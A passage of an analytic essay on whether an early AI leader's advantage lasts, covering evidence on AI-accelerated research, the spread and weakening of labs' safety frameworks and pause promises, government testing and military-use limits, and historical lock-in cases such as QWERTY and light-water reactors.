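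But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the gain would have been 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the response is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### What the laboratories report

Cunningham and colleagues collect several 2026 accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI which suggest that AI's role in research is growing fast, although both companies have reasons to make their products look impressive. At Anthropic, the average engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at making research decisions, its 2025 models did better than the researchers half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. OpenAI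 reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.

It is hard to infer progress from the figures for code and computing power. An engineer can add eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, especially if AI writes long programs where a person would have written short ones. A share that grows a hundredfold must have started below 1%, so OpenAI may still be using only a small part of its computing power this way. The comparison of research decisions is more informative, because it concerns judgement, which many people expected AI to acquire last.

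Workers may also overestimate how much AI helps them. A trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced programmers. In a 2026 survey by METR, an independent evaluator, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The true figure could differ between companies, since Anthropic's staff can use models before anyone else, but a gap that wide is a good reason not to rely heavily on either number.

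### A test of research judgement

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, directly measured one part of research, which is deciding what experiments to run and what to conclude from them. They gave AI models eight research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. A separate AI wrote the code, so that a model couldn't win by being a better programmer. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single advanced chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each.

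The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that human standard, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. The uncertainty in this estimate is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then.

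Progress doubled every 14.6 months throughout when measured by the quality of the models' best solutions, regardless of the computing time they took. AI has therefore become much quicker at finding the kind of solutions experts find, but its best solutions have not started improving any faster.

By a rough calculation, whether the gain is large enough for a self-sustaining loop depends on the measure used. The leading models gained roughly 17 points on Epoch's index between November 2025 and October 2026. At that pace, doubling every three months is a gain of about 16% per point, slightly above the 15% the loop needs, while doubling every 14.6 months is a gain of only about 3%. Even the higher figure doesn't prove that the loop is sustaining itself, because choosing experiments is only part of research.

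Jaffe and Sherburn designed their problems to give quick results that are easy to check, but real research often doesn't. They also chose the problems themselves, so they didn't test whether AI can tell which questions are worth asking. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *IdeaTaste*. They gave AI models the scientific literature up to 2025, asked for research proposals, and compared these with what researchers actually published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. This method penalises good ideas that no human happened to have, so it may underrate the models somewhat.

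### Limits from chips and experiments

Even excellent AI researchers may have to wait for experiments to finish. OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. If testing better ideas takes more experiments, a developer that doubles its AI research staff without adding chips may gain little. Researchers have tried to estimate how well extra labour can replace experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

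A bottleneck in one part of the work can also limit the gain from improving another. Suppose training a model takes two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by only 45%, and even if that step became free, it would fall by only half. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, such as making programs run faster, so it might produce a burst of progress that ends once the harder parts limit the rest.

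There is also some evidence that better algorithms depend on bigger computers. Algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5 times for small ones. If that pattern reflects how AI works, even a large number of AI researchers would soon run out of useful discoveries if their supply of chips were fixed. But developers may have found methods that suit large computers because they were planning to buy large computers. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different methods and find them.

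Eth and Davidson accept that experiments are expensive and training a new model takes months, but think developers could work around both problems. Better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient. If this continues, each round of research could take less time than the one before, though whether the rounds would shorten quickly enough is still a guess.

A shortage of computing power would weaken recursive self-improvement but wouldn't necessarily help followers. The American advantage in chips might then preserve a lead in AI without making it very large, and having been first would matter little.

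If the feedback loop becomes self-sustaining, a leader still has to keep rivals from sharing the benefits. Anthropic sells Opus 5.5, so a competitor with access, authorized or not, can use it to plan experiments even if its own models are worse. To extend its lead, the leader would have to use better, private models for its research, or its rivals would have to lack the chips to run the experiments. A rival might still steal a private model, which is one reason Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a leader could get far ahead.

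## Have the first developers' safety commitments lasted?

A developer that leads for only a few months could still have lasting influence if its rivals adopt its rules. Safety frameworks are a good test of this. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, so competitors and lawmakers have had three years to copy it. Anthropic also keeps a public log of its changes to the framework.

### How the frameworks spread

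OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. A few days later, at a government summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write their own. They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). Each agreed to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. On paper, other companies had adopted Anthropic's commitment to hold back models that were too risky, as well as its practice of writing a framework.

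In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic that had adopted frameworks by early 2026. Z.ai promised at Seoul to publish one but still had not done so in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Most of the companies copied Anthropic's if-then structure, in which dangerous abilities trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic says some also built biological-weapons filters like its own. The companies were slower to copy measures that would let someone stop a release. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisory group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure that ties the decision to release a model to whether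 it has crossed a danger threshold.

It is hard to say how much Anthropic caused this spread. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewriting of Anthropic's policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea of such policies. The British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have been responding to METR or to governments as much as to Anthropic.

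In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a more direct influence. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is believable because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers. But Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, and the account makes his own strategy look good.

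### What became law

Lawmakers also drew on the frameworks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. If a developer changes its framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Neither law sets a level of danger at which a company has to stop.

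The European Union went somewhat further. Its AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and otherwise to take steps such as keeping the model off the market. The code therefore contains a version of the promise to stop, although each company defines "acceptable" for itself. Meta refused to sign the code.

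These laws make it harder for companies to abandon frameworks altogether. They could also discourage ambitious promises, because a company that must follow whatever it publishes has a legal reason to publish less. Anthropic deals with these requirements in a separate compliance document and keeps its own policy voluntary.

### The promise to stop

Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. But according to Williams and Freund, a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, made this exception much broader by letting the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

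Anthropic made smaller changes too. In the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days late, and it then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level of danger before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released its first model under that standard.

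Anthropic gave reasons for each change. For instance, it argued that rushing tests made them worse, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the danger the standard addressed. These arguments are reasonable, but a company that can revise its rules shortly before they apply is less constrained by them than the original wording implied.

OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025, when it revised its framework to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released such a system, while Anthropic's allowed it to act when a rival was on course to pass a threshold. Under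 either clause, the least careful company could lead others to lower their standards.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argued that if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, they would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer study the best models.

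Anthropic had also expected its tests to give clearer answers. Its models now know enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can't show the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time it ended. A company that isn't sure its own model is dangerous will have trouble persuading competitors or governments to act.

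In Anthropic's view, politics made this worse because governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic's case is weakest on timing. In the policy, the company concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because it expected this to happen, and nobody will know what would have happened if it had paused first. Competitors might have ignored the pause, or governments might have taken the danger more seriously.

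Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It now only recommends stronger measures to the whole industry, including security good enough to keep hostile states from stealing a model. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals didn't match them. It now promises weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

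### When Anthropic would still delay

The latest version that Anthropic has published, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. An appendix lists three situations in which competitors affect what Anthropic must do:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
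| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic has committed to delay when it is comfortably ahead or when every company near the frontier is careful. It has not promised to delay if several companies are close together and some are careless. That is roughly the present situation, since the best American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and differ widely in how careful they are.

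A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated research. It can do so by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or by doubling the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms would each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two years' progress in one year would be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough, because twice the effort may not bring twice the progress.

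Anthropic decided in November that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't cross the threshold on its own, though it was unsure. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model.

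Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could sell a model that crossed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. Under the current version, once the research threshold is met, Anthropic must carry out plans such as recording all its important AI development work, checking those records for threats, and publishing progress reports. The appendix's first commitment to delay applies only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no rival will soon reach the same point, and Google and OpenAI are too close for it to have that evidence.

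Anthropic can still delay voluntarily, and it did so three weeks later. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, or how reliably the model does what its makers intend. Amodei said the delay was a precaution, not a response to an incident, and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

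The delay shows that Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, went too far when he concluded a month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. But Anthropic does less alone than it asks of all developers. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try out a wait of 14 days.

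### How people read the change

Karnofsky defends the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by pointing out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't share them. He admits that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself to keep them.

Some of them got that impression from Anthropic's staff. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalls that in almost every conversation about the policy, employees called it an explicit commitment and invited him to hold the company to it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, asks how much Anthropic benefited from people's belief in promises it later withdrew. This matters for the race to the top because a company gains recruits, customers and goodwill when it makes a promise, but bears the burden of keeping it later,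 if at all.

Williams and Freund were hostile to the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind; keep the promise and later use the exception, which would tempt it to play down the danger; or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still worry that other companies will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without disclosing more in return.

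The Future of Life Institute reports that by June 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. OpenAI revised its clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, so Anthropic can't have caused that change. The companies were more likely responding to the same competition. Several now say they would support a pause if all the important developers, including those in China, stopped together under terms everyone could check.

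Anthropic now offers more information in place of the old promise. It committed to publishing a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including models it uses internally when these pose significant extra risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, six months after the first. The company also publishes safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed one of these in October, nearly three months early. The goal was to have an automated system that finds ways around the company's biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them.

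Outsiders can check some of this, but not enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was running at 1.97 times the normal pace, just short of double, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

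METR had seen those figures, which were not public. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. Protecting a lead therefore conflicts with letting the public judge whether the leader is being careful. Even so, METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disagree with Anthropic, which a company's self-assessment would not allow.

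### Do later entrants score lower?

If the first developers' practices spread evenly, companies that came later should be about as careful as the pioneers. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index allows a rough comparison. It collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, such as whether they test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The founding years and the dates of the first frameworks in this table come from the companies' public histories:

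| Company | Overall score | Founded | First framework | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2021 | September 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2015 | December 2023 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2010, as DeepMind | May 2024 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | 2004 | February 2025 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 2019 | None | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 2009 | None | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | 2023 | February 2025, as a draft | No |
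| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 2023 | None | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 2023 | No full framework | No |

The three youngest companies have the three lowest scores, averaging 0.48, compared with 1.67 for the other six. But Anthropic is younger than the remaining five and scores highest, so a company's age explains little. The scores more closely match the date of a company's first safety framework. Among the five companies that have published one, the later a company published, the lower it scores. This is partly circular, since frameworks are one of the six areas the experts graded. Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee a good score either, since xAI has one and scores below two Chinese companies that have none.

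A company's nationality may matter as much as its timing. Chinese companies make up three of the bottom five, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect China's regulations rather than the companies' own choices. Mistral comes last, although it is based in Europe, which has some of the strictest AI rules. A company's wealth could matter too, because a small developer has fewer people to spare for tests and reports.

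The method also rewards openness, in part because answering the survey is one of the 37 headings. The four companies that didn't answer got the four lowest scores, and a company that shares little may look more careless than it is.

The institute itself campaigns against racing to build superintelligence. Another of the headings is whether a company's leaders endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Two headings out of 37 can't explain a gap as wide as the one between Anthropic and Mistral. But the experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades secret, so outsiders can't tell how much any heading counted.

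The best overall grade, Anthropic's, is only a C+. In the area that covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, no company got more than a D+, and six of the nine failed. By the institute's standards, the gap between the first developers and the later ones is therefore a gap between mediocre and bad. The institute's evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so the scores don't reflect OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face the following month.

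### Letting the government test first

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. The institute has since become CAISI, which now also tests Chinese models. Google, Microsoft and xAI made their own agreements with it in 2026, so the practice spread from two leading developers to their main American competitors within about two years.

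Government testing spread because it suits the companies. The government does much of the testing, and the companies get expert advice on security and weapons without having to share it with competitors. An agreement to allow testing also doesn't oblige a company to hold back a model that does badly. Even xAI signed, although the Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw no sign that it had a meaningful safety team. If a company with so little interest in safety will sign, the agreement probably isn't much of a burden.

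Companies may have wanted to stay on good terms with a government that could stop them anyway. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department cited national security and used its powers over exports. Testing might have spread even if OpenAI and Anthropic had refused in 2024, because the government had its own reasons for wanting access.

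### Limits on military use

Companies have loosened their limits on military use. OpenAI removed its general ban on military and warfare uses in January 2024. In November 2024, Meta opened its models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir. Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. By 2026 all four were seeking defence work, as xAI and Mistral already were.

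Anthropic still refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in late February 2026 it gave Anthropic a deadline to agree. Anthropic refused and lost the contract. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened its business with defence contractors too.

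OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But it accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had rejected, so its limits depend more on existing law and technical safeguards. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from getting what it wanted, though it may have made OpenAI more eager to state its own limits.

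The public gave Anthropic some credit. In the days after the refusal, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Supporters of a race to the top expect this kind of reward, but it wasn't enough to make OpenAI or xAI turn the Pentagon down.

The limits Anthropic defended were also narrower than they may sound. The Future of Life Institute describes reports linking Claude to an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children at a school during the war with Iran. When journalists pressed Amodei, he said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use would not have broken Anthropic's rules because a human made the final decision. A developer that can't see how a customer uses its model has to trust the customer to follow its rules.

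### Is cost the explanation?

In most of these cases, companies have copied the easy procedures, such as publishing a framework and letting the government run tests. They have weakened or dropped more demanding commitments, including promises to pause, security strong enough to stop state hackers, and broad bans on military work. One exception is Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, which cost money and annoy some customers. Anthropic has kept them, and some rivals have built their own. Another is that Anthropic gave up the Pentagon contract, in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause.

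A filter is roughly the same burden on a company whether or not its rivals have one, and the company can keep improving its models while running it. A pause sets a company back more the closer its rivals are. A company six weeks ahead that pauses for six months will end up behind, while a company two years ahead loses only part of its lead. This fits Anthropic's appendix, where the company's firmest promise to delay applies only when no rival is close.

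The Pentagon contract doesn't fit so well, because a rival was ready to take it. Anthropic may have held firm there because the contract made clear which uses the Pentagon wanted, whereas the company spent months unable to decide whether its models had crossed a threshold for biological weapons. When a promise takes effect only if a company declares its own product dangerous, the company has many chances to put off the declaration. This is a guess from very few cases, and Amodei's personal convictions may explain as much.

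Timing also makes demanding promises look more fragile than easy ones. A company that promises a report has to produce it within months, while a promise to stop at some distant level of danger requires no sacrifice until models reach that level. When sixteen companies signed such a promise at Seoul in 2024, none of them had a model that would obviously trigger it. The promise only became hard to keep as the models improved, so its rapid spread is weak evidence that the companies were ever willing to keep it.

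In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) shares Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's worry that rivals copy a leader's haste as well as its safeguards. He argues that if the industry's best practices are still far from good enough, spreading them doesn't make up for the added haste. Amodei partly agrees. In the same essay that defends the race to the top, he writes that being ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that the strategy still works, though less well, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, a careful developer could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

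A law could make restraint less of a competitive disadvantage by requiring it of every developer at the same time. So far, laws in California and New York mostly require what the leading developers were already doing, and no American law requires a company to keep the safety promise that sixteen companies made in Seoul.

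## Do early technical designs last?

A company can drop a promise by publishing a new document, but a technical design is harder to drop once other people have built machines, skills and businesses around it. A developer that loses its lead could therefore still affect how AI turns out if its early designs last and keep doing what the developer intended.

### How a few early adopters can settle the winner

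*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models designs with increasing returns, meaning each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Learning and network effects can both cause this.

In the model, two designs, A and B, compete. Half of the adopters prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each picks whichever design is worth more to them on arrival and keeps it. Suppose people value their favourite at 10 and the other at 5, and every earlier adopter of a design adds 2 to its value. If A is two adopters ahead, its lead adds 4, which is less than the 5-point preference for B, so people who prefer B still pick it. If A is three ahead, its lead adds 6, and everyone picks A from then on.

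Take six people, three who prefer each design:

| Order of arrival | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| The three who prefer A come first | 6 | 0 |
| The two kinds alternate | 3 | 3 |
| The three who prefer B come first | 0 | 6 |

The people and their tastes are the same in every row. Only the order differs, and it determines whether A wins, B wins or the contest stays undecided.

In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, people who prefer B choose A once A's lead exceeds their preference for B divided by the value each adopter adds. Here the preference is 5 and each adopter adds 2, so the threshold is 2.5 and a lead of three is enough. If A is x adopters ahead and neither side has yet won, A's chance of winning is (x + 3) ÷ 6. One early adopter raises it from a half to two-thirds, and a second raises it to five-sixths. Going first helps a design in this model,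 but a design that starts two adopters ahead still loses one time in six.

A worse design can also win without any luck. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, design A starts with a value of 10 and gains 1 with each adopter, and design B starts at 8 and gains 3. The first person picks A, which makes A more attractive to the next person, and nobody ever tries B. After ten adopters A is worth 20, while B would have been worth 38 if the same ten people had picked it. A subsidy of just over 2 would have persuaded the first person to pick B, but the eleventh would need more than 12 because A is now worth 20 and B is still worth 8.

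In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the article, Arthur (1983) acknowledges that in the model nobody owns the designs or sets their prices, and adopters can't wait to see which one wins. If the benefit of extra users eventually runs out, both designs may survive.

### The keyboard dispute

The best-known real example of an early design that lasted is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how it became the standard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that its metal arms would jam less often. Remington began making the machine in 1873, and by 1880 the United States had only about 5,000 of them. Rivals soon built typewriters without these arms. Some of them had a keyboard with ten letters in one row that could spell more than 70% of English words.

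According to David, QWERTY won because typists first learned touch typing on Remington's machines, in the late 1880s. Typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had, and offices wanted the machines most typists knew. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but typists couldn't easily retrain, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, which David calls "the wrong system".

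His evidence that it was wrong came mainly from a rival layout that August Dvorak, a professor in Seattle, patented in the 1930s. The US Navy tried it during the Second World War and reported that typists' output rose by about 74%, according to the Library of Congress (2023). Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reply that there is almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse. In *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in *Reason*, they say they traced a copy of the Navy's report to a society of Dvorak enthusiasts after several national libraries failed to find one.

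The report compared 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout with 18 who practiced further on QWERTY. The Dvorak group's speed rose by 75% and the QWERTY group's by 28%. But the testers measured the Dvorak group's improvement from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests alone hid almost half of the QWERTY group's improvement. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, was the Navy's expert on such studies and reportedly ran this one himself.

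In 1956 the American government ran a better trial. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed. When they trained further alongside ten QWERTY typists of equal skill, the QWERTY group improved faster, and the government kept QWERTY.

*Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) defends David, noting that Liebowitz and Margolis's own sources include results that put Dvorak ahead by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Yet *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) calls QWERTY's inferiority a misconception. A 5% advantage would be real but small. A typist who retrained for 100 hours would need about 2,000 hours of typing, roughly a year of full-time work, to make up that time. Experienced typists could sensibly refuse to switch even if beginners would do slightly better with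 Dvorak.

A laboratory experiment also counts against the idea that people often get stuck with bad designs. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), by Jane Takes On History, reports that in 2009 Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose repeatedly between competing products and found no case of them staying with the worse one. However, a short experiment can't reproduce years of habit.

Both sides of the dispute accept that QWERTY lasted, but they disagree about whether it left anyone much worse off. A later design that is only slightly better may therefore fail to displace the first, while a far better one has a good chance. Remington's competitors also sold QWERTY machines, and the layout gave Remington no control over what people typed.

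### From submarines to power stations

Light-water reactors use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. They produce most of the world's nuclear power, although Cowan (1990) writes that experts consider them inferior to other designs. He attributes their success largely to the US Navy, which adopted them early for submarines and spent heavily on developing them.

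The nuclear submarine *Nautilus* went to sea in January 1955. The naval team behind it then oversaw a light-water power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. Electricity companies could buy the kind of reactor that American engineers knew best, and light water was entrenched by the time other designs were ready. Its advantage extended to other countries. In 1969 France gave up its own gas-cooled design and began building light-water reactors under an American licence.

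The first reactor to generate electricity, in Idaho in 1951, used liquid metal as its coolant. Light water won out later, and it was the design with heavy investment behind it when the market began to grow. Golder and Tellis's study found the same pattern in consumer markets.

The design still reflected the Navy's priorities. A submarine needs a compact reactor, and a compact core heats up quickly if its cooling fails, as three did at Fukushima in 2011. Large gas-cooled reactors heat up more slowly. But the power companies didn't necessarily end up with the worse design overall. Britain's later gas-cooled reactors were years late and far over budget, and nobody knows how good they would have become with the US Navy's funding.

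The design also outlasted American leadership. Westinghouse, which supplied Shippingport's reactor, filed for bankruptcy in 2017, while Russian, Chinese and South Korean companies kept building light-water reactors.

### The security that the internet's designers left out

An omission from an early design can last as long as a feature. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the basic design of the internet's protocols, the rules that computers follow to exchange data, in 1974. The American military's research network switched to them in January 1983. The protocols were very good at getting data through a damaged or unreliable network, but they didn't encrypt it or check who had sent it. The network's users were mostly universities, military sites and contractors, who largely trusted one another.

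Under the original rules for email, senders could put any return address they liked. The networks that make up the internet also accepted other networks' information about where to send traffic without checking it. Billions of people later came to depend on this trust. In February 2008, Pakistan's telephone company tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally took it offline across much of the world for about two hours.

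By then too much equipment relied on the protocols for anyone to replace them, so engineers added security on top. Netscape introduced encryption for web pages in 1995, but twenty years later fewer than half of page loads were encrypted. In late 2015 a non-profit organisation began giving websites free certificates, which they need for encryption, and in 2018 Google's Chrome browser began labelling unencrypted sites "Not secure". By the end of 2020 more than four-fifths of page loads were encrypted.

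Another repair, which signs internet addresses so that an attacker can't quietly redirect people to a fake site, has been adopted much less widely. Engineers published it in 1997, but most .com addresses still have no signature. Adding encryption to a website protects its visitors at once, whereas signing its address helps only those visitors whose networks check signatures. Websites and networks have therefore each had a reason to wait for the other.

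A leader in AI that puts off security work may therefore create security problems for everyone who builds on its design. The web's history also shows that others can fix some of these problems, especially if a few companies control what most people use.

### Does a leader's safety device spread if it shares it?

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons based in Europe. These locks, which later became electronic, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. The United States wanted its rivals to have them too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. That December a Pentagon official described the locks in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet government would hear about them.

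The Soviet Union developed its own locking devices, but its leaders already kept nuclear weapons under very tight central control, so they may have wanted such devices anyway. Britain, the closest American ally, did not use them on its own bombs. Until 1998 the Royal Air Force armed those bombs with a key like one for a bicycle lock. The Royal Navy had objected that codes would imply its officers might disobey orders. Even the US Navy kept the locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War.

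After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, but American officials concluded that they couldn't legally hand over the locks. Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons, and Pakistan made its own locks.

The idea was easier to share than the device, because governments want their weapons to work only on their orders. The device is part of the warhead, so a country that shares it reveals secrets, and a country that accepts it has to trust the giver. A similar difference could matter in AI. A method that stops an agent from acting without its operator's permission protects the operator, so a rival would probably want it. A filter that stops paying customers from asking how to make a pathogen mainly protects people other than the operator, so a rival has much less reason to copy it.

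Safeguards can also increase the danger they are meant to reduce. Better locks made it easier for the United States to keep thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, close to a possible war. A developer that trusted a new safeguard might likewise give its AI agents work it would previously have considered too risky.

### Which early AI designs have lasted?

Google's transformer is still the standard design for language models, but it is changing part by part. Its central step, attention, compares every piece of a text with every other piece, so doubling the text's length quadruples the work. In 2025 the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot published Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, models that use attention in only one of every four layers. The other three use a method whose work only doubles when the text doubles in length.

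Increasing returns help explain why the transformer has lasted. Chip designers and programmers have spent years making its calculations run fast, and engineers know how to fix its training runs when they go wrong. A rival design has to beat the transformer without this help. But customers never see the design inside a model, so developers could use a different one in their next model without asking anyone to relearn anything. That makes the transformer much easier to replace than QWERTY, and it will probably last only as long as it stays competitive.

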